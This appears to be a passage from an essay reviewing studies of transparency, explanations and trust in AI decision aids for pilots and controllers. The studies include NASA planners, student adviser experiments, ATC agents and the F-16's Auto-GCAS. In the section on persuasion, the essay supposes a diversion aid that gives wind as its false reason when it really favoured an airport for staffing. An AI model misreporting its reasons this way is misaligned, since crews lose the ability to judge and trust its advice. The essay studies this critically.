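O'Neill objects to premise 3 because she thinks disclosure does little for people who cannot assess what they receive. Falling Walls' *How Intelligent Accountability Can Stop Bureaucratic Excess and Improve Governance* reports her view that accountability needs "more relevant standards of communication than a focus on transparency typically demands". Nguyen gives the example of an economist who puts spreadsheets on a public server. Anyone can download them, but only another economist can use them to decide anything.

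Assessing information is harder than understanding it. A captain might read in a test report that the aid was right in 38 per cent of 13 cases in icing, and understand every word. But judging how much 13 cases can show requires some statistics. The captain would also need to know whether the cases resembled real flights and whether the testers had looked for other weaknesses. Pilots are not specifically trained to assess test results in these ways.

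This is a strong objection to giving pilots a maker's files, but the argument for openness doesn't depend on doing so. Pilots already use technical information that other people have assessed for them. A pilot interviewed for Zhang, Liu and Hußmann's *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021) explained that he just checks that the hydraulic pressure needle is in the green range, and doesn't mind whether the figure is 260 or 280 bar. An aid could similarly mark its fuel estimate as unreliable whenever the aircraft is on one engine in icing.

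The pilot can use the green range without being able to derive it, because an engineer has worked out where it should begin and end. Presenting information in a usable form therefore answers O'Neill's objection only if the people who prepare it are competent and honest, and the pilot still has to trust that they are.

### Relying on experts

If experts have to assess the information anyway, pilots might do better to trust their verdict. This objection accepts premise 1 but denies that openness towards pilots is therefore needed, because certification could make up for their lack of experience. As Nguyen points out, human knowledge is so vast that everyone depends on experts in most fields. Pilots, for example, rely on engines whose metallurgy they have never examined. An aviation authority has engineers, access to test results and the power to refuse approval, so it is reasonable for pilots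 to trust its judgement over their own reading of the files.

The experts' knowledge has limits too. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. The software standard of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because no method could show with enough confidence that software met one. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the standard for this, but acknowledged in their 2011 article that some readers had taken the same difficulty as a justification for it. On either view, a certificate is a judgement that the evidence is good enough, and it should carry less weight where that evidence is weak.

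A bigger problem is that a certificate is a single verdict on the whole system. A captain who knows only that the authority has approved the diversion aid has no reason to treat the icing flight differently from any other. To help on that flight, the authority must also tell the captain the limits of its approval.

Trust in an institution also needs some basis. Experts who work out of sight can use their full skill, as Nguyen notes, but they can also be careless or biased. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that an audit is not worth having if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy. She says a good audit supports trustworthiness, and so indirectly helps people decide when to trust and when to refuse.

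The dependence objection therefore succeeds against the idea that every pilot should inspect the training data. There is still a strong case for showing the data to the authority and telling pilots what the authority found. Independent researchers or pilots' associations with technical staff could also check some of the authority's work, so that pilots don't have to depend on a single institution.

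### Persuasion without information

One objection to premise 4 is that an explanation can make pilots more willing to accept a recommendation without helping them judge it. Earlier research reviewed in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that explanations often lead to blind trust, even among experts in the task. A fluent account of calm winds and long runways might reassure a crew as much in the icing case, where the recommendation is wrong, as in the gust case, where it is right.

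A manufacturer might reply that persuasion helps if the aid is usually right, since a pilot who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones makes more correct decisions by accepting more of them. But if ten recommendations in 100 are wrong, a pilot persuaded to accept 90 per cent at random instead of 60 would also accept an average of nine wrong ones instead of six. The harm could easily outweigh the gain if accepting a wrong diversion is much more dangerous than rejecting a good one.

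Persuasion of this kind also depends on concealment. Moore (2018) discusses "well-leading" speech, in which experts steer a lay audience towards a conclusion while leaving out some of the complications. Experts cannot admit to this strategy without defeating it. It works only on people who already trust them, and it can backfire if the audience discovers what they left out. Suppose a display gave wind as the reason for recommending an airport, when the aid had really favoured it because the airline had staff there. Pilots who found out would have good reason to doubt the display's other explanations.

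Defenders of openness can answer that such a display is not transparent, because its explanation is false. This answer covers the invented wind explanation, but not an explanation that is true and merely reassuring. The better reply is to judge explanations by how they affect pilots' reliance on the system. If pilots who see an explanation accept more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, it has informed them, but if they accept more of both, it may only have persuaded them. Experiments can then test whether premise 4 holds for a particular display.

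### What pilots in the Munich studies wanted

For a 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues at the Munich research institute fortiss and LMU Munich asked three test pilots and a former airline pilot what they would want from an AI assistant. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes each, and the four pilots had flown 9,230 hours on average. They talked less about whether AI would be trustworthy than about whether it could cope with complicated situations without adding to their work. When they did discuss trustworthiness, they mainly wanted explanations for suggestions that differed from their own view. One pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, and asked of AI, "How does it tell how good it is?"

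In a second study, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three pilots mock-ups of a diversion aid over video calls, using the example of a passenger with a heart attack. One version ranked airports by criteria that the pilot had set. The other made no recommendation but pointed out possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. The researchers then asked the pilots what they would do if the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system had no information about.

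The pilots did not accept that they should have to watch for such gaps. One said he would not use a system that required this, because "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself". Another said a system with so much influence on the decision would need information about the no-fly zone. Storath and colleagues concluded that pilots demand "guaranteed trustworthiness" and refuse to calibrate their trust during an emergency.

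The same pilots didn't want to follow the aid blindly. The two airline pilots among them said they always check information. All three wanted to know where the system got its data, and one suggested links to the original weather reports and notices. None was interested in the system's inner workings.

In the study that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023, seven of the eight pilots said they would have to be able to rely on the system before using it at all, and did not want to have to consider whether it was correct while making a decision. Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision first. These answers are compatible if the pilots were thinking of two different tasks. Comparing a displayed fuel figure with the gauges takes a few seconds and is part of a pilot's normal work. Working out whether the aid's fuel model is valid for the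 present conditions is a research problem that a crew with a dying passenger has no time to solve.

Small samples can show that some experienced pilots hold a view, and why, but not how common the view is. Even if the eight pilots had been a random sample, seven of them holding a view would be compatible with anywhere from about 47 to 99.7 per cent of all pilots holding it. When all three pilots in the earlier stage agreed on something, as many as 63 per cent of pilots could still have disagreed, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The samples also weren't random, since the airline pilots all flew for German airlines and volunteered through mailing lists. They watched a demonstration of the aid but did not use it themselves, so their answers are predictions of what they would do.

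One early finding reversed. After three interviews, Storath and colleagues reported that pilots seemed to prefer the version that only pointed out problems. In the full group, five preferred the version that ranked airports and two preferred the other. This result is also weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 45 per cent of the time if each pilot were equally likely to prefer either version. The finding that pilots refused to calibrate their trust in an emergency has somewhat better support, because it persisted in the full group and the pilots gave a practical reason for it.

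Some of the pilots' remarks are also relevant to premises 4 and 5. The ranking version coloured a cell green when an airport met a criterion. One pilot thought this could cause overtrust, while another said seeing a lot of green for his chosen airport would give him a "good feeling". A third said a pilot could use a screenshot from a certified system to defend a decision in court. Pilots might therefore follow a recommendation they doubt because it would be easier to justify afterwards.

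Storath and colleagues suggest that pilots could gradually learn an aid's strengths and limits if it supported them on every flight. The pilots liked this idea, and four of the eight in the full study said they would need to become familiar with a system in normal flight before relying on it in an emergency. Daily use would teach them how to operate the aid and read its display, but it would mostly show them how the aid performs in ordinary conditions. The rule of three also applies to those flights.

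A maker also cannot give pilots an unconditional guarantee, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini set out. If it had enough evidence for the conditions covered, it could offer a narrower guarantee, for example that the fuel estimate stays within a stated margin except in heavy icing. Pilots would have to learn the exception before the flight, or the aid would have to detect the icing and withdraw the estimate. The crew would then have much less to work out about the aid after an engine failed.

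## What experiments show about explanations in flight

The Munich pilots predicted how they would treat an aid's recommendations, while other researchers have given pilots recommendations with and without explanations and recorded what they did. Most of these experiments had fewer than 20 pilots, so the most precise results come from students doing a simpler task. An experiment also needs some wrong recommendations to show whether explanations improve reliance, because accepting more advice will always look like an improvement if all of it is good.

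### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner to help crews choose a runway when an aircraft is damaged or the weather is bad. It estimates the risks of flying to each airport, approaching the runway and landing, then ranks the options. In an early simulator test, many pilots preferred a long runway even when a shorter one had better weather and wind, and those who made this mistake tended to crash. They might have chosen differently if the display had shown the risks more clearly.

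Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested this idea with 12 airline pilots, all with more than 5,000 flying hours. Each pilot worked through six diversions around Denver, presented as PowerPoint slides with no time limit. They used three displays for two diversions each:

- **Control** gave the weather, runway, facilities and route for each option, in random order and without the planner's opinion.
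- **Value** added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt.
- **Logic** also rated the route, approach and runway separately and gave a reason for each rating, such as "The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

Pilots trusted the planner most with the Logic display and least with the Control display, and the differences between displays were statistically significant overall (*p* < 0.05). All 12 pilots preferred Logic, and one said it "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed".

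However, the only two displays that differed significantly were Logic and Control. Pilots using Control never saw the planner's assessment of any airport, so this comparison combines the effect of getting advice with the effect of getting reasons for it. Comparing Logic with Value would isolate the effect of the reasons, but that difference was not significant.

In three of the experiment's six diversions, pilots should have questioned the planner's advice. They had information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger was ill, and its top-ranked airport was therefore not the best one. Ho and colleagues asked the pilots to rank five options and calculated the correlation between each ranking and the planner's, where 1 means that the rankings were identical and 0 means that they were unrelated.

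| Average correlation with the planner's ranking | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same information as the pilots | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked something the pilots knew | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the planner had all the information, showing its percentages made pilots agree with it more, and adding reasons had no further effect. When it lacked important information, the percentages had little effect, but pilots agreed with it more once they also saw reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing and caused overtrust. This would be a serious problem, but the evidence for it is weak, because each figure is based on only about 12 rankings and the differences within each row were not significant.

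The correlation is also a poor guide to which airport a pilot would have flown to. Under the usual formula, a pilot who swaps the planner's top two airports scores 0.9 despite choosing a different airport, while one who keeps its first choice but reverses the other four scores 0. Counting how often pilots ranked the planner's first choice first when it was wrong would have been more informative.

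The explanations did not significantly change the pilots' workload, but the pilots had no time limit and no aircraft to fly, so they could read as much as they liked. The experimenters explained in training that a 34 per cent chance of landing at the first attempt does not mean a 66 per cent chance of crashing, because a pilot can usually abandon the approach and try again. A crew seeing the figure for the first time in an emergency could easily misread it.

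### The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner

NASA later built the same method into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for ground operators who would each help several airliners flying with reduced crews. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reported a more realistic test with 12 airline pilots in this ground role. Each pilot had to find runways for six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios, for a total of 36 diversions.

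This time, all three displays recommended a runway, which makes the comparison fairer than in the earlier study. The baseline gave no explanation, a second display added the chance of landing at the first attempt, and a third added the reasons.

Trust again rose with the amount of explanation, and pilots checked the recommendations less often. They looked at the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time with the baseline display, compared with 28 to 44 per cent with the other two displays (*p* = 0.015).

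Pilots also used the percentages to decide when to look for alternatives. When the planner estimated the chance of landing at 80 per cent or more, they explored other airports for 37 or 38 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 74 per cent when they had no explanation. When the chance was 40 to 65 per cent, they explored in about three-quarters of cases, whichever display they had. This is a sensible way to divide attention among six aircraft, and pilots without the percentages did not do this. The written reasons made no clear difference to checking or exploring.

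Transparency had no significant effect on how often pilots agreed with the planner (*p* > 0.10), so the results don't support the abstract's claim that pilots also agreed more often when the planner was more transparent. Average acceptance was between 73 and 95 per cent in every condition, which left limited room for an increase.

Even a clear increase would not have shown better reliance, because Sadler and colleagues planted no errors. The recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's own calculation, so pilots who skipped the checks lost nothing. Pilots could tell from the percentage how difficult the landing would be, but not how likely the planner was to be wrong. A diversion aid that overestimates fuel in icing could show a reassuring percentage for the farther airport, and a crew that then checked less would be less likely to find the error.

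*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), a chapter from a 2016 conference, reports on trust among 13 transport pilots. It covers the same experiment that Sadler and colleagues report, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Sadler and colleagues describe the chapter as a separate examination of their data, and both publications give the same test result for trust. Neither explains why the chapter counts one more pilot. The chapter says two-thirds of the pilots were captains and three-quarters knew the region, which is possible for 12 people but not for 13.

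The chapter also reports that pilots trusted the unexplained recommendations less if they had already used one of the other displays. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect disappointment at losing a feature. Pilots who had only ever seen the plain display might trust it more than this experiment suggests.

### The German advisory system

One way to avoid this problem is to give each pilot only one version. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, did this with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. She extended IPAS, DLR's advisory system for emergencies, to normal flights, where it would monitor the route and destination and warn the crew of problems. The AI for this did not exist yet, so she scripted its messages with help from two pilots and an engineer.

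Nine pilots used a system in which they could open pages showing where a message came from and the reasons for an airport's rating. The other nine used the same system without these pages. Ternus matched the groups by age and attitude towards AI. Each pilot flew part of a flight from Dublin to Munich, where the crosswind rose above the company's limit, and part of one from Madrid to Munich, where snow threatened to close both runways.

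The explanations had no clear effect on trust. On a seven-point questionnaire designed for air traffic control, the group with explanations averaged 4.50 after the first flight and the group without them averaged 4.04. After the second flight, the averages were 4.67 and 4.37. On one of the general questions about trust in the system, the two groups had the same average rating both times.

Only one of the trust questions showed a significant difference. After the second flight, pilots who received explanations agreed more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.78 against 2.67 out of 5). But they had received more information, so this answer may show only that they noticed it. Ternus also tested many questions, so one or two significant results could be expected by chance.

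The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With nine pilots in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 1.4 standard deviations. The difference of 0.46 points after the first flight was about half a standard deviation, and detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 70 pilots in each group.

Several pilots forgot that they could click on a message for more explanation, and did so only after a reminder. Two pilots found the amount of text demanding, and several found the pop-up notifications distracting. Yet seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more explanation than they had.

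The pilots particularly valued seeing the source of the data, and some wanted a link to the original report, as one pilot in the Munich interviews had. With a source, the crew can check a message themselves rather than rely only on the system's stated reason. Ternus measured usability and trust but did not measure whether pilots could reject wrong advice.

### Right and wrong advice in a student experiment

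The best evidence about wrong advice comes from a group at the University of Western Australia. In the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 undergraduates 200 missions and a computer adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. In each mission, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the importance of each factor varied between missions. Rain and other conditions could change the figures.

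For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the adviser had calculated the figures for both vehicles.

| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
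| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for wrong advice. In 100 missions, a typical student given more detail accepted about four more of the 75 right recommendations, but still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Besides the rise in *d′*, the students became more inclined to accept advice in general.

In practice missions before the experiment, the same students chose the better vehicle about 83 per cent of the time without the adviser. With the adviser, they were right on about 83 per cent of missions when it gave less detail and 87 per cent when it gave more. The adviser was right only 75 per cent of the time, so it seems to have helped them only when they could see how it had reached its answer. The real benefit may have been smaller, since the practice came first and consisted of only 20 missions.

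More detail did not slow the students down, because the display showed them figures, such as adjusted fuel, that they would otherwise have had to calculate. Written reasons may not have this advantage. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 128 people recruited online to work out which of six moving ships was hunting or shadowing their own. An automated aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw a written explanation for the choice.

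The highlighting made people faster and more accurate, but the statement had little effect on any part of their performance. Patton and colleagues point out that reading an explanation can compete with the task for attention. Their participants had to remember how all the ships had moved, which left them little attention for anything else. A crew with a failed engine would be in a similar position, and might get more from a corrected fuel figure than from a sentence about fuel. The Australian group also found that more detail did not offset the harm from a second task or severe time pressure.

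It is less obvious why the students didn't reject more of the wrong advice. They could have found the adviser's errors by comparing the detailed display with the map, but they may have thought this unnecessary because the calculation looked complete.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that this depends on how reliable people think the adviser is. Participants learned the adviser's reliability before each set of missions. More detail helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. A certified cockpit aid would count as highly reliable, and pilots might have even less reason to examine its explanations.

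Explanations can also make reliance worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, again with uncrewed vehicles, in which more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell it from right advice.

### Displays of confidence

An aid can show a confidence level instead of an explanation of its reasoning. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The experimenters had told them, accurately, that recommendations with these labels were right 90 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively.

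Compared with the 64 students who saw no labels, this group was no faster or more accurate, and did not report less workload or more trust. They did pay attention to the labels. When the adviser's confidence was only moderate, they rejected 74 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 64 per cent when its confidence was high. But they also accepted less of its correct advice, 87 per cent instead of 91.

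The labels were harmful when the adviser was highly confident and wrong. Students then accepted the wrong vehicle 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for wrong advice in the group without labels. Showing them the adviser's calculations did not significantly reduce this effect.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which pilots used a neural-network aid to detect and handle icing. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others saw a graph of its confidence, which changed during the flight. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias, and many made it a rule to reject the aid's advice when its confidence was low.

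This rule worked because low confidence meant something very different in the two experiments.

| | McGuirl and Sarter | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Pilots | Undergraduates |
| Advice right when confidence was high | 89% | 90% |
| Advice right when confidence was low | 25% | 60% |

Someone choosing between two options with no other information should reject advice that is right less than half the time. A pilot who rejected all the low-confidence advice about icing would have been correct in three cases out of four, while a student who did the same would have been wrong in 60 per cent of cases.

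The students could also work out the answer themselves. Suppose they had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation, which was right 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise relied on their own judgement, which in practice was right about 83 per cent of the time. Half the recommendations carried each label, so they would have been right on about 86.5 per cent of missions. Students without labels were right on 84 per cent, so even a good strategy for using the labels would have gained only two or three percentage points.

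The pilots' rule also had a drawback, because a quarter of the low-confidence advice was right and a pilot who rejected all of it would have lost that help. The confidence display reduced misuse but caused some disuse.

Other differences between the experiments may have mattered. Pilots know from experience what icing does to an aircraft, while the students had only just learned their task. The students also had no second task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded warnings have helped in studies where people did have one, perhaps because busy people have less time to check advice and so depend more on being told when to check it. If so, a confidence display would be more useful in a cockpit than in their laboratory.

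These findings assume that the displayed confidence is accurate. The experimenters made sure that the students' adviser was right 90 per cent of the time when it displayed that level of confidence. A model trained on few flights in heavy icing may display as much confidence in those conditions as in any others. The crew would then be in the position of the students who saw "highly confident" beside a wrong answer, and would probably be better off with no confidence display.

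### Letting people choose how much to see

Designers could avoid crowding the display by showing details only when a pilot asks for them, as EASA suggests. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 in two experiments with 73 and 88 undergraduates. The task was much the same, with an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. On some missions the amount of detail was fixed, and on others the students chose whether to see more.

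Students asked for the extra detail on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, though they did not have to wait for it. In the first experiment 16 per cent of students never asked for it, and in the second 24 per cent never did. They used the advice no more accurately when they had the choice than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, having the choice also increased their workload, possibly because deciding what to look at is itself a task.

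In the first experiment, students tended to ask for more detail on missions they had rated as difficult. Mistakes on high-risk missions reduced their bonus more, but students did not ask for detail significantly more often on those missions (40 per cent) than on low-risk ones (37 per cent).

Difficulty is a reasonable sign that a crew needs help, but the aid's advice can also be wrong when the decision seems easy. A crew might check the details when two airports seem equally good, but not on the icing night, when the display makes the farther airport look clearly better. If the aid can detect that the flight is outside its operational domain, it has to warn the crew automatically.

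Letting people request detail may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe another study in which some people could request information as they needed it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested the full detail on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster than the others and were about as accurate.

The 2025 experiments also compared the two fixed displays, and neither experiment showed that more detail significantly improved people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the second experiment, students shown more detail did better than those shown less in the last set of missions but not in the first, so people may need practice before an explanation helps them.

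The researchers combined the results of six of their experiments to get a more reliable answer. On average, more detail led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the adviser more, but it did not lead them to reject more wrong advice. This is strong evidence about one kind of task and one kind of display. However, the participants were students, and pilots have more relevant knowledge for spotting errors.

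### When controllers could see an agent's mistakes

Air traffic controllers in the UK used that kind of knowledge in a study published in November 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They watched two computer agents direct traffic in a simulated sector and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of plans for the aircraft involved. When the controllers selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that the agent had taken into account. Falcon's display also showed its planned routes.

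The highlighting exposed some poor controlling by Hawk, which had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum separation. Without the highlighting, they might have seen that Hawk was too cautious but not which aircraft it was reacting to.

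In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. The controllers could not work out why, even with the highlighting. They regarded it as overcontrolling, and a competent colleague would have left the aircraft alone.

Falcon showed the controllers more information but was harder to follow. One controller said "it is a lot to interpret" because it also displayed its plans for all the other flights. A complete account of what an optimiser is doing may contain more than a person can use while handling live traffic.

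The controllers often trusted the agents less because of what they saw. One controller described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The controllers frequently judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and sometimes withheld trust from behaviour that was safe but unprofessional. Trusting the agents less was the right response when they controlled badly.

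An earlier assessment had given a more favourable impression. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Hawk and another agent each completed three 30-minute runs under a framework based on how trainee controllers are assessed. Both scored above the minimum in every area, though human trainees should get nearly full marks. The assessors' comments led the developers to change Hawk so that it identified conflicts earlier. Detailed criticism can therefore improve a system as well as users' judgement of it, and the developers would have learned little from a pass mark alone.

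The November study is preliminary. It does not report how many people took part, and it had no comparison group watching the same agents without the highlighting, so some of the faults might have been obvious from the instructions alone. The controllers were also observers with time to talk, and the study did not measure whether they would have stopped a bad instruction while managing traffic themselves.

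Even so, several factors plausibly explain why these controllers found faults that many students missed. They had firm standards, and the agents made mistakes often enough to keep them suspicious. The researchers had also chosen the display after discussions with controllers, who already think in terms of which aircraft matter to one another. The controllers could compare an agent's choice with their own at a glance, as a crew could check the fuel burn assumed in a diversion aid's calculations against the engine gauges.

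## What pilots know before they fly with a system

Pilots form opinions of a new system before they use it. They read the manual, take a course, hear what colleagues think and perhaps know something about the company that built it. This earlier knowledge can affect how a pilot treats all of the system's recommendations, whereas a display can explain only one at a time. It is also the main way pilots benefit from development transparency.

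### The missing experiment

A direct test of development transparency would be fairly simple. Experimenters would give one group of pilots a manual that included the diversion aid's test results and known weaknesses, and another group a manual with only operating instructions. Both groups would then see the same right and wrong recommendations on the same display. No such experiment with pilots seems to exist. The flight-deck experiments with explanations varied what the display showed, not what pilots knew about how the system was built. The remaining evidence comes from case studies, in which information about development is mixed with many other factors, and from experiments in other fields, which are only indirect evidence about pilots.

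*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), one of these indirect experiments, asked 520 people recruited online to imagine investing inherited money through a robo-adviser, a program that chooses investments. One group learned nothing about the program's quality. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the program's processes as unbiased, and a third read that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser instead.

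These descriptions had almost no effect on how much people trusted the adviser or how much they invested, though they did affect how well people thought they understood it. Learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed then changed participants' trust substantially. The money was imaginary and the participants had no training, so pilots might respond differently to a certificate they know is hard to obtain. The descriptions were also general assurances, with no mention of any particular kind of market in which the program did badly. The equivalent for pilots would be learning that the diversion aid is weak in icing.

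The other experiment gave people a specific reason for errors. As *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises it, Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to decide whether a soldier was present, with help from a simulated "contrast detector". Participants who saw the detector make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. Those who had the explanation relied on it more. Dzindolet and colleagues' own article, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), adds that the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Explaining errors can evidently make people more willing to rely on a system despite its mistakes, without helping them recognise which answers are wrong.

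### What the F-16's collision avoidance system does

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is the best-documented case of pilots coming to trust a new automatic system. It is designed to prevent crashes in which fighter pilots fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from hard turns. These crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

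*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed. Engineers specified these steps, so a pilot can learn exactly what the system is meant to do. This would be harder with a model that learned its behavior from data.

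Development began in 1984, but the system entered the F-16 fleet only in September 2014. Lack of funding caused part of the delay. Some decision-makers thought that good pilots did not crash and so did not need the system, and combat equipment tended to be funded before safety equipment. Pilots were another obstacle. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide set for air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite the lives the system could save.

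### Why nuisance activations mattered

An unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack run or put the aircraft somewhere the pilot did not want to be. Pilots could switch the system off, and it could not prevent a crash while it was off. The engineers therefore ranked their design principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

Systems before Auto-GCAS only warned the pilot, and pilots often switched them off because of false alarms. A 2005–06 study of the case for Auto-GCAS found that the rate of ground collisions had not fallen despite the many warning systems added.

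To find out what counted as too early, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell when a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found time worked better. Pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. An F-16 flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 375 metres in that time.

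This result also showed why a warning would not be enough. Even pilots who know where they are need at least two seconds to react to a warning and begin a proper recovery, so the warning would have to come at least two seconds before the last moment when a recovery could begin. That is half a second earlier than pilots would tolerate. Automating the recovery removed the reaction time and also covered cases in which the pilot was unconscious.

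The 1.5 seconds also had to cover the system's own errors. The map, the sensors and the prediction of the aircraft's path are all slightly inaccurate, so the system has to start a little early to be safe. If the total error had required more than 1.5 seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between a system that annoyed pilots and one that sometimes let the aircraft hit the ground.

The engineers also used flight evaluations and pilots' comments to settle on the manoeuvre, a roll and a 5 g pull, which resembles what pilots learn to do themselves. A gentler recovery would have had to start earlier and would have felt like interference.

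### What the test pilots trusted

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, is a study of 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. The researchers gave the pilots questionnaires, interviewed them, watched test missions, and went to pilots' conferences and social events.

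*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports the reasons these pilots gave for trusting the system. The most important was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also mentioned the reliability they had experienced in testing, the familiar manoeuvre, and two arrowheads on the display that moved toward each other as a recovery approached.

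The designers expected that Auto-GCAS would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents of this kind. This figure estimates how many accidents the system could prevent and does not measure how often it makes a mistake in service. A pilot who heard only "98 per cent reliable" could easily confuse the two. Training flights helped because pilots could feel when the system acted and what it did, and could check that it did not intervene the rest of the time.

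Koltai and colleagues also found something close to an effect of development transparency. Pilots said they had trusted Auto-GCAS more before flying with it because they thought well of its developers. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineering and management teams, that these people were competent, and that they could have honest conversations with them. But this trust rested on personal acquaintance, which a manual cannot provide to an airline pilot who has never met the developers.

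The respect seems to have had some basis. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, who said they felt responsible for the test pilots' lives and withheld their own trust until the data supported it. The engineers also understood what pilots would accept. On a ten-point scale of automation, 80 per cent of the engineers and 65 per cent of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots had already seen the system work, which may be why they wanted less control than might be expected of fighter pilots.

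Eleven of the pilots marked their trust on a graph, at first contact and at the time of the study. A diagonal line represented trust that exactly matched the system's capability. Their trust tended to start below the line and move towards it, and for most it ended slightly below. They called this remaining doubt healthy scepticism and said it was part of their training. However, the pilots judged the system's capability themselves, so this result, like Rehman's survey, shows only that people believed their trust was well calibrated.

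The arrowheads showed pilots how close they were to an automatic recovery, and some worried that colleagues would use them as a guide to flying lower. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he already felt more comfortable at low altitude. Pilots who helped develop the system tended to want the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use tended to want them on. Koltai and colleagues suggested settling the matter with a simulator experiment comparing the altitudes pilots flew at with and without the arrowheads.

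Some pilots, by contrast, thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. This attitude could lead to disuse.

### Rumours and operational pilots

Pilots who had not worked on Auto-GCAS relied more on what others told them, some of which was wrong. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that the system had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft did not have it installed. Other pilots mistook a similarly named system they had flown with for Auto-GCAS. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if an engineer or manager did, so a respected pilot can quickly correct a rumour or spread one.

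The Air Force then wanted to know how ordinary F-16 pilots would respond. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The system had been in service for only a few months when a report published in February 2015 credited it with its first save, an F-16 over Syria.

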